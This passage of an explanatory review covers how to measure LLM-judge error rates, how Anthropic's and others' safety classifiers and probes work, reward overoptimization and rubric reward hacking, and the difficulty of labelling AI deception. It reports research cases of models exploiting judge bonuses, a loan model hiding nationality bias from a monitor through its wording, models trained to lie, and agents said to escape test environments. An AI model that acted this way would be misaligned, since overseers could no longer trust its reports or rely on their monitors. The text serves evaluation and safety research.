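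The judge's error rates may change when the chatbot changes. Suppose a new version gives harmful answers 3% of the time, but these answers are subtler and the judge catches only 35% of them. With false alarms still at 2%, the judge again flags 3% of answers. Developers who reuse the old calibration will report 1.5% and miss that the rate has doubled.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which judges' error rates depended on which model they were grading. Two judges graded biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when grading Gemma than when grading Qwen. This ability is commonly measured by J, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. For the judge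 Mistral Large, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +13.7 |

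The raw scores already favoured the wrong model, and the shared calibration made the error much larger because the correction divides the raw gap by J. Dividing −12.7 by Qwen's J of 0.38 gives about −33, and the 95% interval of −49 to −19 excluded the true value. Separate calibrations removed the false confidence, but the interval for Mistral Large then ran from −64 to +53, too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference identified the better model but overestimated its lead.

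Fiedler recommends reporting J for each evaluated model, and the difference in J between them, before trusting a comparison. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing a calibration, but a small one isn't enough to justify it. On mathematics questions, for example, J was moderate for both models, and any difference between them could have been due to chance. The two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared calibration made Gemma look clearly less accurate.

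### Biases that more verdicts cannot reveal

Developers would like to correct a judge's bias without human labels, for example by estimating how much it favours long answers. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that pairwise comparisons can't provide this information. In the usual model, the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends on

(quality of A + c × elaborateness of A) − (quality of B + c × elaborateness of B),

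where c is the judge's taste for elaborate answers. Now raise the quality of every elaborate answer by one point and lower c by one. Every predicted verdict stays the same, so the data can't distinguish a judge that likes elaborate answers from a judge that correctly sees that they are better. On 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of c fitted equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

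Software will still return a value for c, but that value comes from an assumption built into the method, usually that elaborate answers are no better on average. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the correction helped when this was roughly true but removed real quality from the scores when better answers also tended to be more elaborate.

More varied data can solve the problem. If developers show the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate version, any preference must come from the presentation, which reveals c. In a test like this, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate version every time. Someone must still check that the two versions have equal content, and that check is itself a kind of human label. Xu and colleagues also used small sets of trusted labels to decide whether to apply a correction. With ten or more labels, their test never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions,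 though their data can't rule out an error rate of up to 6%.

Reliability statistics that need no labels have a similar weakness. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 science answers from known parts, so the correct verdict on each checklist item was known. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have scored almost the same, so 0.52 is not evidence of a mediocre judge. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, changing only the mix of answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Comparing Haiku's verdicts with the correct ones was more informative, showing that it accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

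### Limits instead of exact error rates

Sometimes developers know only a range for the judge's error rates. An upper limit on harm needs just a minimum sensitivity. The harmful answers that the judge catches are among those it flags, so sv can't exceed q, and

v ≤ q / s.

If the judge flags 3% of answers and catches at least 60% of harmful ones, at most 5% of answers are harmful. Like the proof-based limit for the braking car, this limit requires only a miss rate. If developers also know that the false-alarm rate is between 1% and 3%, the Rogan-Gladen formula lowers the limit to 3.4%.

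In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) look for the failure rate and judge error rates that best explain all the verdicts, but allow only error rates within set limits. This stops a small, unlucky sample from producing absurd values. The method cut the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. The limits come from the same human labels, though, and the result is biased if the limits exclude the true error rates.

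A safety decision may only require showing that the share of harmful answers is below some maximum. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that maximum into a threshold for the share of answers the judge flags, then lowers the threshold to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Suppose at most 2% of answers may be harmful, and the judge flags 70% of harmful answers and 2% of harmless ones. A chatbot exactly at the limit would have 3.36% of its answers flagged. If the judge's two rates are estimated from 200 harmful and 2,000 harmless labelled answers, limiting the chance of wrongly approving a chatbot to 5% lowers the threshold to about 2.8%, so a chatbot with 3% of its answers flagged fails. With 12,000 harmless labelled answers instead of 2,000, the threshold rises to 3.1% and the same chatbot passes.

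The chatbot could pass without the judge if people labeled about 2,000 randomly chosen answers and found no more than 29 harmful. Feng and colleagues likewise find that their test beats human labels alone only when the judge is good enough.

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a different kind of guarantee. They measure how much a judge's scores change when an irrelevant feature such as formatting is altered, then compress the scores and add random noise so that such changes rarely have a large effect. The guarantee covers only the biases they measured and others no larger, so a judge that approved the same dangerous advice in every format would still satisfy it.

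### Finding enough rare cases

If people label n random answers and find none harmful, the harmful share is probably below 3/n, a limit known as the rule of three. If the true share is v, the chance of finding no harmful answers is (1 − v)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when nv is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand harmless answers therefore support a limit of 0.3% with 95% confidence. To support a limit of one in 10,000, people would have to label 30,000 answers and find none harmful. If they found one harmful answer, they would need about 47,000 in total.

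Checking the answers a judge flags doesn't show how many harmful answers it missed. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 100,000 answers, and people read all 100 and find 20 harmful. They then read 3,000 of the unflagged answers and find none harmful. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged answers could still be harmful, which is about 100 answers. The judge may therefore have caught only 20 of 120 harmful answers, a sensitivity of 17%. Reducing this uncertainty would require reading more of the unflagged answers.

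Developers can get additional harmful examples by writing them or by oversampling the categories where they are common. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a judge test that over-represented rare categories and used weights to undo the imbalance. Weights work when the examples come from real use, but invented examples may be easier to recognise than real violations, in which case the measured sensitivity will be too high.

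*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as impractical for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It describes splitting the rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplying their probabilities. For example, five steps with a one-in-ten chance each would give one in 100,000. This method works best for a specific output that a program can recognise. If the event is "harm", a learned model would have to score the steps, and its errors would affect the result.

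### When qualified people disagree

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues, for example, assume that labellers agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. When harm is rare, small labelling errors can greatly distort its estimated rate. If 1.5% of answers are harmful, and labellers miss 10% of those and wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones, they will report that 2.3% are harmful. More labels of the same quality would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error. A second careful reading of every answer marked harmful would remove many of the wrong marks.

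Reviewers sometimes disagree without any of them being mistaken. Suppose three pharmacists independently read the same 2,000 answers about drug doses. All three call 12 answers harmful, exactly two call another 10 harmful, and only one calls a further 26 harmful.

| An answer counts as harmful if | Harmful answers | Share | Caught by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pharmacists say so | 12 | 0.6% | 11 (92%) |
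| At least two say so | 22 | 1.1% | 17 (77%) |
| At least one says so | 48 | 2.4% | 28 (58%) |

Developers who report only the majority verdict would give a harmful share of 1.1% and a sensitivity of 77%, which hides that both figures depend on how strictly one reads the standard. If the limit is 2%, the chatbot passes on two readings (0.6% and 1.1%) and fails on the third (2.4%). It is more honest to report all three rows, with each pharmacist's own rate and the usual statistical interval for each figure. Labelling more answers will narrow those intervals, but it won't reduce the difference between the readings.

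The pharmacists should record their verdicts before discussing them. Discussion may reveal that one of them overlooked a drug interaction, and they can correct that mistake. If they still disagree, the standard could define a harmful answer as one that most of a panel of pharmacists would call harmful. The panel's verdict would then be correct by definition. The judge could still fail a test against it, because the pharmacists reach their verdict without the judge.

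## What changes when a learned evaluator guards or trains the system?

An error rate measured on a sample of outputs describes how an evaluator handles similar outputs. The rate mostly still applies when developers use the evaluator to block harmful outputs, though false alarms can far outnumber real detections. When they use it to train the system, the outputs shift towards ones the evaluator misjudges, and the measured rate stops applying.

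### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic guards some of its Claude models with monitors trained from a list of written rules, which it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method. For example, the rules for chemical weapons permit explaining high-school chemistry but restrict help with acquiring or purifying certain chemicals. A language model that was not trained to refuse writes questions covering each category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples to produce more, add harmless text from contractors, and fine-tune two language models on the result. One classifies what users write. The other checks Claude's answer as it appears and predicts after each token (a word or part of a word) whether the whole answer will be harmful,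 so it can stop an answer partway through.

The monitor learns the constitution's concepts as the generating model interprets them, because that model writes the training examples. Each example takes its label from the category that developers asked the model to illustrate. If the model's idea of high-school chemistry includes a procedure that a chemist would restrict, the monitor learns to allow it.

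Sharma and colleagues also relied on a model for testing. They graded answers with rubrics that a model had written, and they acknowledge that this grading had trouble separating harmless knowledge from instructions someone could act on, which is the same boundary the rules were meant to draw. A chemist could check that boundary more directly by reading a few hundred generated examples near it, which is far less work than labelling a training set.

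In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 successor, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues train one monitor on the scores of another classifier that had itself learned from generated examples. They found that the original labels worked about equally well, so the extra step between the rules and the monitor seems to have done little harm. But both sets of labels come from a model's reading of the rules, so comparing them can't reveal a mistake in that reading.

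Clearer rules leave less to guess for a model that generates examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly available classifier, uses a constitution that lists legitimate contexts, such as journalism and victim support, next to each kind of harmful request. It uses these contexts to generate harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which covers sorting legal notices, sets the labels before generating the text. A program picks the facts of an imaginary notice, such as its deadline and sanction, and computes the labels by fixed rules. The system then generates text to match. The text may still express the facts badly, so the paper also tests whether the wording is ambiguous and whether superficial features give the label away. Computing labels by fixed rules works for "urgent", if people are willing to define urgency by deadlines and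 sanctions, but not for "harmful".

### Refusals and cost

The first classifiers blocked over 95% of test attempts to obtain chemical-weapons information, compared with 14% for Claude without them. They raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Cunningham and colleagues reduce the computation needed by screening in two stages. First, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of values that Claude's neurons already produce as Claude writes the answer. For a typical open model, they estimate that a probe needs about 1/20,000 as much computation per token as a small separate classifier. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned language model, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

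| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first design | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (first design, rebuilt) | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, escalating to a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, escalating to a probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds roughly 1% extra computation and that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. The rebuilt first design refused 0.073%, and the final rate is only about a third lower than that, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the new architecture, such as different thresholds or rules.

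Nearly all traffic is harmless, so a refusal rate of 0.05% means the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%. The refusal rate doesn't show what share of harmful traffic the monitor catches in real use. Cunningham and colleagues measured detection only on conversations that testers had deliberately tried to make harmful.

Other companies use similar designs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe with two thresholds, where a model that takes more compute handles only the inputs whose scores fall between them. According to *Exstill* (2026), Google DeepMind uses probes to catch misuse of Gemini for cyberattacks, and OpenAI uses significant compute to monitor all tool-using work by its Astra model for misalignment.

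### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. A million exchanges then divide up as follows.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,000 | 1,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 998,900 | 998,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,095 flags, about 9%, are correct. Catching every harmful exchange would barely change that share, but halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 16%. If one exchange in 1,000 were harmful, about 49% of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

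Whether it is acceptable for only 9% of flags to be correct depends on what a flag leads to. If it only blocks one answer, 1,000 people in a million exchanges are mildly inconvenienced and 95 harmful answers are stopped. If it closes the user's account or alerts the police, the monitor is indefensible without a human check. Reviewers who read all 1,095 flagged exchanges would find 95 of the 100 harmful ones, with much less work than reading all million.

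A second stage helps most when its false alarms are unrelated to the first stage's. Suppose a probe escalates 5.5% of harmless exchanges and a second classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them. If these errors are independent, both stages flag only about 55 harmless exchanges per million. If together they also catch 95 of the harmful ones, 63% of flags are right. But if the second classifier's false alarms all fall on exchanges that the probe also escalates, such as toxicology homework, both stages flag 1,000 harmless exchanges per million, and only 9% of flags are right. Developers therefore have to measure the second stage on the traffic that reaches it. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also caught more harmful exchanges than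 either did alone.

In a car, a monitor may check whether an input is unfamiliar instead of looking for a particular hazard. For example, Cheng and colleagues proposed a warning for neuron values outside the range seen in training. Comparing a value with a range is a fixed check, but the range is only a proxy for whether the network can handle the image. A network may miss a child behind a van on a familiar street, and may cope well with an unusual advertisement on a bus. Even a low error rate can also produce frequent false alarms. At ten frames a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of frames raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Engineers could require several flagged frames in a row, but the monitor would then react more slowly to real problems.

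### Selecting by score selects for mistakes

An evaluator used as a monitor doesn't change the system, but in training its scores determine which outputs the system will produce more often. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to select for high scores. A chatbot writes n answers to a question, and the developer keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, so choosing the highest score favours overrated answers as well as good ones.

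Suppose 70% of a chatbot's answers about drug doses are sound, 29% are plainly bad, and 1% are wrong but so persuasive that the judge scores them above every sound answer. The judge scores the plainly bad answers lowest, so it gets 99% of the answers right.

The selected answer is persuasive but wrong if at least one of the n answers is, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It is plainly bad only if all n are, which happens with probability 0.29ⁿ. So it is sound with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.29ⁿ.

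| Answers to choose from (n) | Judge's accuracy on all answers | Judge's accuracy on selected answers | Selected answers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 70% |
| 4 | 99% | 96% | 95% |
| 16 | 99% | 85% | 85% |
| 64 | 99% | 53% | 53% |
| 256 | 99% | 8% | 8% |

Choosing among four answers helps a lot, but choosing among 64 is worse than not choosing, even though the judge is just as accurate on the chatbot's answers in general. The direction of the judge's mistakes matters more than their number. If the 1% of answers it misjudged had been sound ones that it scored too low, choosing among more answers would have done no damage.

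The same judge would also fail as a monitor of the selected answers. Before selection, it catches 29 of every 30 bad answers. With n = 16, nearly all the remaining bad answers are ones it scores above sound answers, so it catches almost none. Developers who select or train with one evaluator therefore need a different one to guard the result.

Not every kind of error makes selection harmful. Suppose each score is the true quality plus random noise, and the two are independent and follow bell curves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that an extra point of score then brings, on average,

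variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

extra points of quality. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, that is 0.8 points. Selection disappoints, but it never makes the outputs worse. For quality to fall, the errors have to be of another kind, such as the few very large ones in the dose example.

### The curves from 2022

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far selection can go before quality falls. They needed a true score for millions of answers and couldn't afford human labels, so they instead used a large reward model, a network trained to predict people's preferences. They trained smaller proxy models on labels from this "gold" model, optimised language models against each proxy, and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

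They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, a number for how much the optimised model's outputs differ from those of the original model. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for n = 4 and 3.2 for n = 64. If d is the square root of this number, the gain in gold score is roughly

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

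where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In reinforcement learning, the system produces outputs, receives scores, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β, and by twice that distance the whole gain has gone. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

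Larger proxies and more training comparisons delayed the decline or made it smaller, while a larger language model didn't over-optimise more. The experiment used models from the GPT-3 family, and the gold model was correct only by definition. It showed how the judgments of two learned evaluators diverge when a language model is optimised against one of them, and people's judgments may differ from a proxy's in other ways.

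Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true quality:

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M random draws from a bell curve is only slightly better than the best of M. If the gain is proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons raise it by only about 40%.

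In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the annotator and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a curve based on √log M fitted the best achievable gain very well. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact form is less certain than the general finding that returns from extra labels diminish quickly. The theory covers labels that people choose in advance, without knowing which answers the optimised model will produce.

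### Training against a rubric

Since 2025, developers have increasingly used rubrics to train models on questions that have no checkable answer. Each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria, such as "mentions the maximum daily dose". A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. Training with a rubric still rewards whatever the judge accepts, even though it looks safer than using a single score because people can read the criteria.

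In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met and calculated the share that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected.

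| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria. By the end of training, most of the new credit it gave was for criteria that no panel member counted as met. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, such as accepting answers that met half of a two-part criterion or covered the right topic without making the required point. The panel also consists of models, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule out that it shares errors with the training judges.

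A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the models on the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also much longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% to criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content. Training had exposed a gap between the written standard and what its writers wanted, and even a judge that applied every criterion perfectly wouldn't close it.

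Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known error in the judge's scores so that they didn't have to argue over which judge was right. They added a bonus whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself. They tested four features on two sets of tasks, and models learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases, after 68 to 478 training steps. This took longer when the feature was less common in good answers than in bad ones. Models trained with an exploited bonus did worse on the relevant test than a model trained without one. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, the untrained model scored 42.8, the model trained without a bonus 47.4, and the one rewarded for self-praise 36.1.

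This effect can occur without retraining a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on contract and compliance software, describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. A judge's approval of the agent's reasoning rose from 23% to 80% because the agent had started using the terms the judge checked for, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

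### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Fixed checks are the easiest remedy where they exist. In Wahi's system, a change to the agent's instructions has to pass several mechanical tests, and a judge's approval can't override a failure. One test, for example, rejects instructions to read files or run commands. Over about 50 rounds, the checks stopped or reversed 13 changes, including one after which an agent's pass rate fell from 89% to 33%. Wahi didn't run the system without the checks, so their total benefit is unknown, but accepting that change would clearly have been a mistake.

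Optimisation can exploit fixed code too. In one of Wahi's experiments, a program rewrote a judge's instructions to bring the judge's ratings closer to people's. It replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning usable ratings. The testing software filled the gaps with a default rating of 3, which happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings, so the placeholder scored better than the real rubric. Only a human check caught the fault.

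An evaluator held out of training can show when to stop. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a Qwen model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade it every 20 steps. Sonnet's score peaked at 31% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. A constant difference in strictness couldn't explain the decline, because Sonnet's score would still have risen if the answers were improving. Sonnet cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, so using it to grade every training answer would have been expensive.

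The level of such a score deserves less trust than its trend. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) kept 45 rubrics, the answers written to exploit them and the judge's scores unchanged, and varied only the model-based check that decided whether an answer was dishonest. The share of rubrics counted as exploited was 33%, 76% or 67%, depending on the check. Even a trend can mislead if the held-out judge misses the same faults as the training judge, as models often do. And if developers keep choosing whichever training method the held-out judge scores highest, they begin to optimise against that judge as well.

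Held-out cases have a similar purpose, but there need to be many of them. Wahi argues that one improvement is genuine because the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain is only two cases, and repeating an unchanged test typically moved the result by up to one case, so this is weaker evidence than the similar percentages suggest.

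Yang and colleagues also tried to make the rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. On science questions, the base model's held-out score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were ignored. This one-line change is useful, but it only slows the decline.

Limiting optimisation works in principle, and in the dose example a developer would stop at n = 4. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly use a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did no better than stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues suggest allowing a KL divergence of about log(pM), but developers would have to estimate p. With either approach, developers still need some independent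 measure of quality to locate the peak.

Fresh human labels on the selected outputs provide that measure. With n = 64, labelling 100 random answers from the chatbot would reveal about one of the judge's mistakes, compared with about 47 for 100 selected answers. The methods for correcting a judge's error rate also work again, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample of the selected ones. None of the training experiments above tested this with people, and Aouad and colleagues leave labels collected during optimisation to future work, so the case for it rests mostly on arithmetic. But developers could try it cheaply. In the dose example, 200 labels at each of n = 1, 4, 16 and 64 would be enough to show that quality peaks near 4, even if nobody knew beforehand which mistakes the judge makes.

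## What if there are no agreed examples, as with deception?

Collecting fresh labels works when people can recognise the fault. A pharmacist who reads an answer about drug doses has most of the evidence on the page, though another pharmacist may interpret the standard differently. With deception, labellers may agree on what the word means but still lack the evidence to apply it. The test log proves that the coding assistant's report was false, since it listed two failed tests as passed, but to call the report deceptive, labellers also need a theory of what the assistant believed and intended.

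### Two definitions

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes honest mistakes and known falsehoods that aren't meant to mislead. The paper focuses on strategic deception because a model capable of it could behave well during safety tests and badly afterwards, so observing its behaviour might not be enough.

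Ward and colleagues (2023) proposed a definition that refers only to behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it for games between two agents. Agent S deceives agent T about a statement φ if

- S intentionally causes T's decision,
- T believes φ, and φ is false, and
- S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

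In their example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat. Its opponent sees this choice and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for the move that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). Suppose the opponent attacks only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller then gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating, so it defends, and the opponent wrongly treats it as strong. If the opponent were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would get 3 points for retreating and only 2 for defending, so it would retreat. It therefore defends in order to prevent the attack. The signaller also defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural test a weak signaller doesn't believe that it is strong.

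A program can check all of this because the rules of the game list every observation, move and payoff, but nobody has such a list for the coding assistant.

| What the definition needs | War game | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Is φ true? | The rules determine it | The test log shows it |
| Does the listener believe φ? | Follows from the opponent's moves | Someone has to ask or infer |
| Does the speaker believe φ? | Compare its moves for each type | Rerun it with different logs and interpret the result |
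| What does the speaker want? | The payoffs state it | Unknown |
| What would an honest speaker have done? | The rules supply an honest strategy | Someone has to choose one |

Suppose engineers rerun the assistant with a log in which every test passed, and it writes the same report. By the behavioural test, it doesn't believe the tests passed. But an assistant that never reads the log would also write the same report with either log. Only intention separates a deceptive assistant from a careless one here, and to test for it the engineers would need to know what the assistant wanted.

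Smith and colleagues point out that it is easier to infer an animal's beliefs than a language model's. An observer can assume that a raven wants food, and then infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, so many combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour.

### Reflex, role-play or a changed belief?

A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe, and Smith and colleagues want detectors for this kind of deception. Many cases are hard to classify. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go out and play. Perhaps it understands what its owner will think, or perhaps it has only learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe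 it, habit is the better explanation.

The same question arises for a model that researchers trained to assess loan applications. It summarised each application, and a second copy made the decision from the summary. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues suspect habit because the training task was so narrow, but say only further investigation could settle it. Researchers could test this by telling the model that nobody is checking the summaries. If it began to mention nationality, that would suggest concealment. If nothing changed, the model might be acting from habit, or it might not believe the message.

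Role-play causes a different problem. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There may have been a breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes, but it also described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing fiction. Under MASK's rules, this answer would count as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model thought there was a President to deceive. When they asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The question may have raised that suspicion, so this is only weak evidence about what the model assumed when it answered the President.

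In another test, the model reads that a correct answer to a virology question will help the user build a bioweapon, and it may reply only with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter, which looks like a lie told to prevent harm. But it then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, which someone who wanted to deceive the user would be unlikely to reveal.

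A prompt can also change what a model believes. Testers often use one conversation to find out a model's beliefs, then label any contradiction in another conversation a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it then said it was. Testers following the usual procedure would call this a lie, but they found it very hard to get Gemini to give up the claim. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it return to its real identity. The researchers conclude that the Qwen instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its answer was sincere.

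### Five workarounds

Testers can avoid judging intentions by looking for known falsehoods, statements that a model makes while believing the opposite. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Telling FIBS* and accept three kinds of evidence for a belief. The conversation may contain clear evidence of the fact, such as a tool's output. The model may state the fact once testers remove the pressure to say otherwise. Or the model may have needed to learn the fact to do well in training. If the failed tests were in the coding assistant's context, they are evidence of the first kind, and anyone can label its report from the transcript. But the label assumes that the assistant took in the test results, and the method misses an assistant that misleads its user with true statements. Smith and colleagues add that role-play and changed beliefs are just as troublesome for this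 method, since it is unclear whether a character's line in a story counts as a falsehood.

Many models reason in text before they answer, and if that text contains a plan to mislead the user, Smith and colleagues consider the label "deceptive" generally unambiguous. But if testers label all other cases honest, they will mislabel any deception that the model didn't write down, and a detector trained on those labels may learn only to recognise talk about deceiving. Future models may also need less written reasoning, or learn to disguise it.

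Researchers can also train a model to hold a secret and deny it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models to believe that the user is a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing. To check that the belief was more than a memorised denial, they asked for translations that depended on the user's gender. One model translated "I went to the bakery" into French using the feminine "allée". The versions built on Qwen 3.6 27B showed the intended belief in 78% of unfamiliar situations like this. Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of earlier models of this type and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

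Their method is circular, as they acknowledge. To prove that a model is lying, testers must show what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Testers can therefore build tests only from lies that some method can catch. Getting a model to reveal what it knows when it has reason not to is a separate research problem, called eliciting latent knowledge. Asking the model directly is unreliable. Llama 3.3 70B had not been trained to have any of four secret habits, but it confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to the relevant questions.

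Cases from ordinary use offer better evidence of belief, because an agent that runs commands and edits files may act on one belief while reporting another. *AgentDecept* (2026) bases its labels on such behaviour, with separate categories for false statements, concealment and evasive wording. In 2025 Smith and colleagues thought that models might not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe agents that have since escaped their test environments and tried to mislead people. These incidents supply more examples, but each has many possible explanations, and someone still has to find out which is right.

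The last workaround is to train a detector on simple lies and hope that it also catches complicated ones. This may work, but Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can confirm that it does without some complicated cases that have trustworthy labels. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Its detector appeared excellent on a mixed test set. When the researchers divided the lies by origin, the detector almost perfectly distinguished truthful answers from lies the model had been told to tell, but barely distinguished them from lies the model told without instruction.

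### How a deception probe works

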